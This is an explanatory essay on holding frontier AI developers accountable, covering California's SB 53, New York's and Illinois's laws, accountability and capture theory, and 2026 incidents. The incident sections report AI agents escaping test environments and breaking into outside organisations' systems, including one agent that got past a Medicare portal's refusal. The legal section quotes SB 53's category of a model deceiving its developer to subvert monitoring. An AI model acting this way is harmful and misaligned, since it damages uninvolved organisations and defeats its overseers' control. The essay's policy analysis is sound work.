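# Holding frontier AI developers to account through oversight institutions, nonprofits and state law

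## Who is involved and why outside scrutiny became an issue

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at the largest scale current computing allows. A few such companies build the most capable systems, and outsiders learn about the risks mostly from tests the companies choose to run and results they choose to publish. California passed the first American law on the subject in 2025, and other states have followed. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Some of those organisations found out only when the developer wrote to them, and in Google's case the public found out because a newspaper had asked.

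### What the law counts as a frontier developer

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States (*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces output of a general kind and can be adapted to many different tasks. The models behind familiar chatbots are examples. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A processor doing a million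 billion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to perform that many, so developers run many thousands of processors at once. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so splitting the work into stages does not keep a model under the threshold.

A frontier developer is any person, which in law includes a company, who has trained or started to train such a model. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, only on large developers.

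According to California Assembly committee staff, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue figure from $100 million and dropping foundation models below the computing threshold from the bill. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers it. Outsiders can check revenue fairly easily, but training compute is harder to check because the developer holds the records.

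The statute names no companies. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the leading AI companies that the White House invited to a meeting in August 2026. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Meta makes the Llama and Muse models. The same four companies had to account for that year's incidents.

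### The incidents of 2026

Developers test how well their models can hack, partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In these tests, the models work as agents, carrying out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. Developers often switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most a model can do, so it is important that the test environment has no route to the outside world. In 2026, several test environments turned out to have one.

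The case that brought the others to light involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. On July 16, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and had told law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose model the system used.

The model was OpenAI's. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's own systems, and on July 20 they connected it with the break-in. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made its involvement public on July 21. By then Hugging Face had begun containing the attack, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement.

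OpenAI had received warnings well before that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on the technical report the company released on August 26. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27. The staff on call that day decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded in the report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

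OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on July 23 and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. On July 27 Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside testing firm whose environment the models had been using, and on July 30 it told the public. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It later reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies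 During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Meta and Google had also used Irregular. According to Fortune (2026), the news site The Information first reported Meta's case. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had exploited a weakness in a third party's service during a test. Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the fault in its test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed.

Google took longer to come forward. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular alerted Google in late July, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). An Irregular spokesperson said the firm had notified "all relevant labs" at that time. Anthropic's notice of July 27 seems to have prompted this, though the dates only suggest it. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but made no public statement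 until The Wall Street Journal, which published its story on September 18, sent questions. Google said the event did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time once it recognised that the systems were real. Industry observers cited by Rediff disagreed and considered the episode a serious containment failure.

The Medicare case in Australia has the clearest record of dates, and it did not come out of a hacking test at all. OpenAI had set an agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. On June 18 the agent met a refusal from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and got in anyway. The rest of the chronology comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*:

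- August 11: OpenAI discovered the intrusion, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past behaviour.
- September 10: OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Another 30 days had gone by, which makes 84 in all.
- September 15: Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency.

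Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24. OpenAI had given notice on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox where researchers normally report security flaws, and Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of that mailbox. OpenAI said it spent the month between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

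The harm appears to have been small. The portal holds aggregate statistics for researchers. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government still set up a taskforce to examine, among other questions, whether anyone had broken the law and whether Australian law suits AI systems of this kind.

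Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many such cases there have been. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited "80 known incidents" when he sued OpenAI in November, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That figure comes from a party to the lawsuit, and the 80 incidents were not necessarily all serious break-ins.

### The public bodies

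State legislators have written most of the binding American rules for frontier developers. The California legislators who come up repeatedly are Scott Wiener, who carried SB 53 in the Senate, Jerry McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) credits McNerney and Bauer-Kahan with bills on AI auditors. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists New York, Illinois and Connecticut as the other states with frontier AI laws, which have different requirements and start dates.

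A bill has to pass two chambers in every state except Nebraska, which has one. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the Californian bill, shows the usual stages: a legislator introduces the bill, a committee examines it, the full chamber votes, and the second chamber repeats the committee review and vote. SB 53 entered the Senate on January 7, 2025, passed there on May 28 and passed the Assembly on September 12, according to Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Legislators can amend a bill at most stages, and if the second chamber changes the text, the first has to agree. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes to SB 53 on September 13, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The governor can then sign or veto the bill. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025; a year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that had also passed both chambers.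 California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. New Californian laws ordinarily take effect the following January, as Moses points out, and a faster start generally needs an urgency clause, which also takes a two-thirds vote.

Governors can also direct state agencies by executive order, without a new law. On September 18, 2026, the day The Wall Street Journal published its story about Google, Newsom issued an order asking agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks of AI developers, among other things. His successor, Xavier Becerra, will inherit whatever results.

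An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can investigate companies and take them to court. After the Hugging Face break-in, a group of Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the case appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

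Federal agencies have mostly worked by agreement with the companies. Tam describes two voluntary arrangements, a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills requiring audits and incident reports, but none had become law by late November 2026. The Department of Justice has meanwhile set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose targets include California's AI laws, according to Moses.

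### Three kinds of nonprofit

Nonprofits hold much of the expertise in this field, and they do different jobs. Advocacy groups try to get laws passed. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature lists Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's source. In California, that makes them the bill's sponsors, the outside organisations that propose a bill and work for its passage, while the legislator who carries it is the author. (LegiScan and most other states use "sponsor" for the legislator.) Encode is a youth-led group and, in Moses's judgement, one of the main forces behind California's frontier AI laws. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety in Californian legislation, but the figure is secondhand, and he suspected that his list of organisations was incomplete.

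Research groups supply legal and policy analysis. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) studies legal questions about AI, including what existing law allows governments to do. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a much older think tank that focuses mainly on foreign policy, now also works on AI governance.

The third kind works on testing and verification. METR evaluates what AI models can do and how they behave. OpenAI asked it and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine a week of the agents' activity around the Hugging Face incident, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards for auditing frontier developers. Fathom promotes independent verification, in which outside bodies assess AI systems against a stated standard.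 It could also count as an advocacy group, since Moses lists it, with Encode, among the organisations that have people actively shaping Californian policy. Irregular also tests models from outside, but it does not belong in this group because it is a company and the developers are its clients.

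## What holding a developer to account requires

The public bodies and nonprofits that dealt with the 2026 incidents had very different powers. Services Australia received an email, METR studied a week of OpenAI's agent activity by invitation, and California's attorney general went to court. Deciding which of these counts as holding a company to account requires a definition strict enough to exclude some arrangements.

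### Bovens's definition and the five conditions

Mark Bovens wrote *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to help establish whether the European Union had an accountability deficit. In it, he defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The definition works for companies too, although Bovens had public bodies in mind.

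An actor's obligation to account for its conduct can be informal or taken on voluntarily, and the consequences can be as informal as bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave parliament to apply the pressure. But Bovens insists that some sanction must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

A relationship can fit this definition and still work badly, because the forum may get misleading answers to its questions. Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, describes the practical work as establishing facts, applying standards to conduct and building the capability to sanction. Combining his list with Bovens's gives four conditions for credible oversight, and research on how industries win over their regulators adds a fifth, independence.

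- Access: the overseer can obtain the evidence it needs and check it, without relying on what the developer chooses to hand over.
- Standard: a stated rule exists against which to judge the developer, and the developer cannot rewrite it at will.
- Judgement: someone outside the company, with the competence to do so, reaches a finding.
- Consequence: a bad finding can cost the developer something, whether the overseer or another body imposes the cost.
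- Independence: the overseer does not rely on the developer for money, jobs or goodwill in ways that could bend the finding.

Bigger sanctions do not automatically satisfy the consequence condition. Ayres and Braithwaite point out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator whose only sanction is too severe for an ordinary offence has, in practice, no way to punish it. They recommend a pyramid of sanctions that starts with persuasion and ends with the loss of a company's licence.

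People often confuse accountability with transparency, legal liability and trust, which all overlap with it. Transparency means information is available. Bovens calls it a prerequisite for accountability, but a company can publish a long safety report without any particular body having to read it, question it or respond. Legal liability means a court can order a company to pay or change its behaviour for breaking a legal duty. This is one form of accountability, and Bovens considers it the least ambiguous because courts apply detailed standards. But a company can also answer to a legislature for legal conduct, or settle a lawsuit without explaining much. Trust is a willingness to rely on someone without checking. It can be reasonable, but it gives the person relying on it no way to find out that it was misplaced.

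### Why a developer's own assurances cannot settle the matter

The argument for outside oversight starts from three claims: developers gain from speed, they hold the evidence about their systems, and they write the standards by which they judge those systems. If all three are true, a developer's word is not enough to establish whether its model is safe. This holds even if every developer is honest and every model is safe.

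A developer's assurance that a model is safe is useful evidence only if the developer would rarely give it for an unsafe model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose nine in ten new models are safe. The developer declares 95% of the safe models safe, but also 80% of the unsafe ones, because deadlines are tight and its tests miss things. Its assurance then raises the chance that a given model is safe from 90% to only about 91%. If an outside tester also passes 95% of the safe models but only 10% of the unsafe ones, a pass raises that chance from 90% to almost 99%.

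One objection to the claim about speed is that reputation and investors already discipline companies. A developer whose models keep breaking into other people's computers should lose customers and find it harder to raise money. This objection has some support, since Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement without an order from a regulator. But customers and investors can react only to what they hear about, and Google made no public statement about its three intrusions until The Wall Street Journal sent questions. The victims had nothing to do with the tests, so the developer does not automatically bear their losses. Reputational damage is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but it works only after someone else has provided access to the information.

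Developers have the evidence that outsiders need to hold them to account. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell whose model had attacked it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. Employees do see this evidence. OpenAI's staff had warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, yet the evaluation went on. Employees can object, and a determined group might well change a decision, but the employer has the last word unless employees can take the evidence to someone outside. The report therefore lists whistleblower protection among the main instruments for increasing transparency.

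Google's reason for not disclosing its intrusions illustrates the problem with a developer setting its own standards. Google may be right that a harmless break-in needs no announcement, but it both chose that rule and decided that it had complied with it.

The usual defence, that only the laboratories have the expertise to write such rules, is harder to dismiss. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, accept that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. They write that the law relies on developers to design their own risk management and gives government the job of verifying their claims. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from consumer products and energy, where regulators can draw on industry expertise and still check safety claims independently. Checking a claim about a model takes different skills from building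 one, and METR and Redwood Research show that some of those checking skills exist outside the companies. They examined OpenAI's agents at OpenAI's request, which suggests that access is at least as scarce as expertise.

### When developers restrain themselves

Developers sometimes hold back even when doing so is against their own interests. These decisions deserve more weight than ordinary assurances, since a company has little to gain from declaring its own product unsafe. Three such decisions from 2026 differ in whether they amount to accountability.

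Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is its published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

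One reasonable argument for the change is that if a rival is close behind, one company stopping alone may do little except change who develops the technology first. But the old pledge was the part of the policy most likely to require Anthropic to give something up, and Anthropic could remove it without anyone's permission. The risk reports may help with access by giving outsiders more to read. The policy fails as a standard because Anthropic can rewrite it, and nobody outside the company had the power to impose a consequence. If the competitive argument is correct, it favours a rule that binds all developers at once, which no single company can write.

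The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gets closer to that. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. These arrangements include potential forums, and an auditor might get real access. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor who found a serious failing could embarrass a company that cared about its commitment, which matters under Bovens's definition, but the accord provides no further penalty for a company willing to accept the embarrassment.

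Of the three, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive act of restraint. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but withdrew the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters relayed on September 28. Giving up a planned release is much better evidence of concern than a promise, but the decision falls short on nearly every condition for accountability. OpenAI ran the tests, decided what counted as failing and could reverse the decision. Shelving a release also doesn't prevent a developer from continuing to test the model, and the models that broke into other organisations' systems that summer did so during tests.

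### How an overseer can end up serving the industry

Handing these decisions to a public regulator would help only if the regulator stayed independent. The Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) gave the classic reason to doubt that it would, arguing that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

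Stigler's mechanism depends on how costs and benefits are spread. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of four companies $100 million and spare each of 300 million people $2 worth of harm. The rule is worth having, because the public would gain $600 million and the companies would lose $400 million. But each company would spend millions fighting it, while almost nobody would spend time defending $2. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the conclusion that small, compact groups are better at organising themselves. Politicians and regulators then hear mostly from the companies. Frontier AI fits this pattern well, because it has a few very rich developers and a public that mostly cannot see the risks.

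Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real but think people diagnose it far too easily. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to share the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested lawyer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that capture happened.

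Stigler proposed inferring a policy's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss object that an industry can gain from a rule by accident, or from a rule that also serves the public. They ask for an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry meant to cause the shift and acted strongly enough to have plausibly caused part of it.

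Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves the public better off than without it. If most capture is weak, as they suspect, repairing the regulator makes more sense than abolishing it, though Stigler's followers tended to treat capture as a reason to deregulate. Deregulation can also be what the industry wants. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, whereas Stigler had expected them to seek rules that kept competitors out.

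Capture is hard to diagnose in the case of SB 53. The law's heavier duties fall only on large developers, so it does not fit well with the idea that big firms use regulation against small ones. Corrosive capture is a more natural suspicion, because legislators raised the revenue threshold after opponents complained. But sparing smaller companies might also be good policy, and the amendment alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

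James Kwak, writing in the same volume, describes a kind of influence that needs no bargain, which he calls cultural capture. Regulators gradually adopt the assumptions and vocabulary of the people they regulate. This could easily happen in AI policy because the expert community is small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 California report and helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the later report, now works at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of its writers, went the other way and joined a California state agency. None of these moves is evidence of capture on its own by Carpenter and Moss's standard, but they show how hard it would be to staff an expert overseer entirely with people who have no connection to the companies.

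### Tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a third party to the relationship between regulator and firm. They begin with a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz. The firm can work towards the regulation's goal or evade the regulation, and the regulator can be flexible or insist on every rule. Each cell below shows the yearly cut in pollution and the firm's cost.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
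|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Evading saves the firm $1 million whatever the agency does, and being strict gains the agency 25 tons whatever the firm does. If they deal only once, the firm evades and the agency is strict, and they end up at 75 tons and $3 million, which is worse for both than cooperation. If they meet repeatedly, each can punish cheating in the next round, and cooperation can last if both care enough about the future.

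The same conditions that allow regulators and firms to cooperate also make regulatory capture easier. A study of 96 Australian agencies found more cooperative enforcement where the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms and where more of the inspectors came from the industry. Rotating inspectors is the traditional remedy for corruption, but it breaks up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

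Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as the weight that an agency gives to the firm's interests alongside its own. The firm's four outcomes can be put on the same scale as the agency's, from 50 for the worst to 125 for the best. If the agency gives the firm's interests weight *a*, tolerating evasion is worth 50(1 − *a*) + 125*a* to the agency, and punishing it is worth 75. Once *a* exceeds one third, tolerating evasion is worth more to the agency than punishing it, so the firm can cheat without being punished.

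However, a little sympathy for the firm can help by stopping the agency from demanding the extra 25 tons from a company that is already cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture, and they want reforms to preserve it while preventing the kind of capture that lets cheats go unpunished.

Tripartism tries to hold companies to account by giving a public interest group three powers. The group gets all the information the regulator gets, so it can see whether the company is complying. It takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, so they cannot strike a private deal. And it has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute, so it can act when the regulator will not. For frontier AI, that could mean a nonprofit that reads the same incident reports and test results as the state, takes part in talks about what a developer must fix, and can go to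 court if the state does not act on a violation.

Letting outside groups bring cases raises the price of capturing a regulator. If it costs a company $1 million to win over each body and a compliant regulator is worth $5 million to it, capturing the agency alone yields a $4 million gain. If five groups can also each bring a case, the company has to spend $6 million for the same $5 million benefit. Some activists will also refuse at any price. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, whom they say a company would be foolish to try to bribe.

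They admit that the groups can be captured as well. Adding a guardian for every guardian would create an endless chain, so they rely on competition between groups. If a group's leaders are captured, members can replace them, or leave and start a rival group, provided they can find out about the leaders' deals. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, later pictured the guardians in a circle, without a final guardian at the top. Competition requires enough people and money to form a rival group, which California may not have, since Moses cites an estimate of perhaps 15 full-time staff working on AI safety legislation there.

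The opposite danger is zealotry. A group may prefer a court fight to a settlement that would reduce the risk, because fights attract members and donations. Ayres and Braithwaite think that exclusion makes this worse, since a group with no access can offer its supporters only symbolic victories. Their evidence was thin and somewhat unfavourable. Scholz found in a study of 34 American states that labour involvement was associated with less effective workplace safety enforcement, though Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that poor enforcement may have prompted the complaints he used to measure labour involvement.

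Their own article *Tripartism* (1991) describes the case for the idea as "purely theoretical". A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underrate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. That worry seems fair for AI, where influence may come more often through shared friends and career plans than through anything like a bribe. Unlike in the pollution example, some AI test results could also help an attacker, so giving every group everything the regulator sees might create a new risk.

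### Full access without sanctions, or sanctions without access

Two hypothetical overseers are assigned to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. One works inside the company and sees every log and message, but cannot fine anyone, stop a test or speak publicly. The other can impose any fine or halt all training, but knows only what the company and the press make public.

The insider would have seen the early warning signs and could have argued with the staff who let the evaluation continue. If the staff were not persuaded, the break-in at Hugging Face would have gone ahead. The outsider would have heard about it only when Hugging Face disclosed it, and would have waited five more days to learn whose model was responsible. There would have been much to punish by then, but it would have been too late to prevent the break-in, and the outsider would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what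 went wrong.

The fear of punishment might still have made OpenAI more careful beforehand. How much more careful depends on the size of the sanction multiplied by how much breaking the rules raises a company's chance of being punished. An overseer who cannot tell which companies broke the rules punishes compliant and non-compliant ones equally often, so even an enormous fine deters nothing. Ayres and Braithwaite make a similar point about uninformed interest groups, which make compliance less worthwhile by sometimes punishing the innocent and missing the guilty. In practice, an outside overseer would get some information from leaks and victims, and might get more by heavily penalizing concealment, but would still struggle to know whether a disclosure was complete.

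The insider's problem is easier to fix. If the insider were allowed to publish findings, the developer would face a consequence straight away. Permission to pass them to a court or regulator would create a stronger one, because in Bovens's scheme one body can investigate and another can punish. But the insider would spend every working day among the developer's staff, hearing their reasons and perhaps coming to like them, and cultural capture is most likely under those conditions.

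## Safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers under state law

Even an outside overseer with strong sanctions has to find out what a developer has done. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and they give some protection to employees who raise concerns.

### What the laws require

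SB 53 mainly requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. According to the text archived by AGORA, the framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

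The developer still chooses what to promise in its framework. SB 53 doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough, and California Assembly committee staff called it "a very light-touch approach". For example, the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. At most, it obliged the company to publish the change and its reasons.

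Once a framework is in force, the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer violates it or makes a materially false or misleading statement about compliance. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends this design. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

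Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to include only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

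This duty applies only when a developer releases a model, and giving a model to an outside firm mainly for testing doesn't count as a release. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were being tested at the time. For models in internal use, a large developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

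New York and Illinois have similar laws. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that all three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, so a company could not avoid them by moving its headquarters. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts cited in the article expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

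When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour reporting deadline and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the law takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois dates and duties in the table come from National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also describes an annual outside audit that neither of the other states requires.

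| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Required | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
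| Reporting deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | The state, with oversight by the new office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which also receives the audit reports |
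| Whistleblower rights | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Included, according to Mondaq | Employees who raise AI safety concerns |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Connecticut's frontier AI law is narrower, and Mondaq does not count it among the state laws that together form a national compliance standard.

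### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

California was the only one of the three states whose law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends on whether it was a critical safety incident. SB 53 defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
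2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

As far as is known, nobody died or was injured, so the first and third do not apply. The second comes closer, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, as happened in the break-in. But the risk has to be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The break-in came nowhere near either threshold, and a fall in a company's share value does not count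 towards the $1 billion.

The remaining ground for a report is deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents were doing roughly what the test was meant to elicit, because it had set up the evaluation to measure hacking. A regulator could reply that the test was not designed to elicit an escape. The regulator would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than found a route that nobody had blocked, and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about this, and the developer decides first whether to file a report.

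News coverage has not clarified the reporting threshold. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of incidents companies would have to report. A year later, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) said the law covered only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that had materialised, which leaves out the deception category. CalMatters' description is still much closer to the statute, and it is right that the bar for reporting is high.

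If the break-in did qualify, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to report it. If discovery came on July 20, when staff made the connection with Hugging Face, the deadline would have been August 4. If the June 27 monitoring alert counted as discovery, the report would have been due on July 12, four days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. SB 53 doesn't define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, advises companies to define the word themselves, which gives a company that investigates slowly some control over when the 15 days begin.

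The 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Nothing suggests the Hugging Face case met that test. SB 53 also does not require developers to tell victims, so a developer could comply fully without telling a hacked company about the incident.

The report can be short. The Office of Emergency Services must ask on its reporting form for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to attach logs, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand them or to inspect the company's systems. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review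 those from the public.

The public would probably not see OpenAI's report. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets anyone request state documents. The legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is fair for a report describing how a model got through a company's defences, but the exemption covers the whole report and never expires. The office or the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The public gets an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

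### The first year

California does not appear to have published any count of the incidents developers have reported. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary is due from January 1, 2027, a year after the law took effect. In February 2026 the office still had no official reporting system, according to Mondaq, and its website gave contact details for developers to use in the meantime.

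A low number in that summary would be weak evidence of a safe year. It's possible that none of the 80 incidents Attorney General Bonta cited met SB 53's definition. If a developer did report one, readers might learn that it happened but not which company was responsible, so they could not compare the company's public account with what it told the state.

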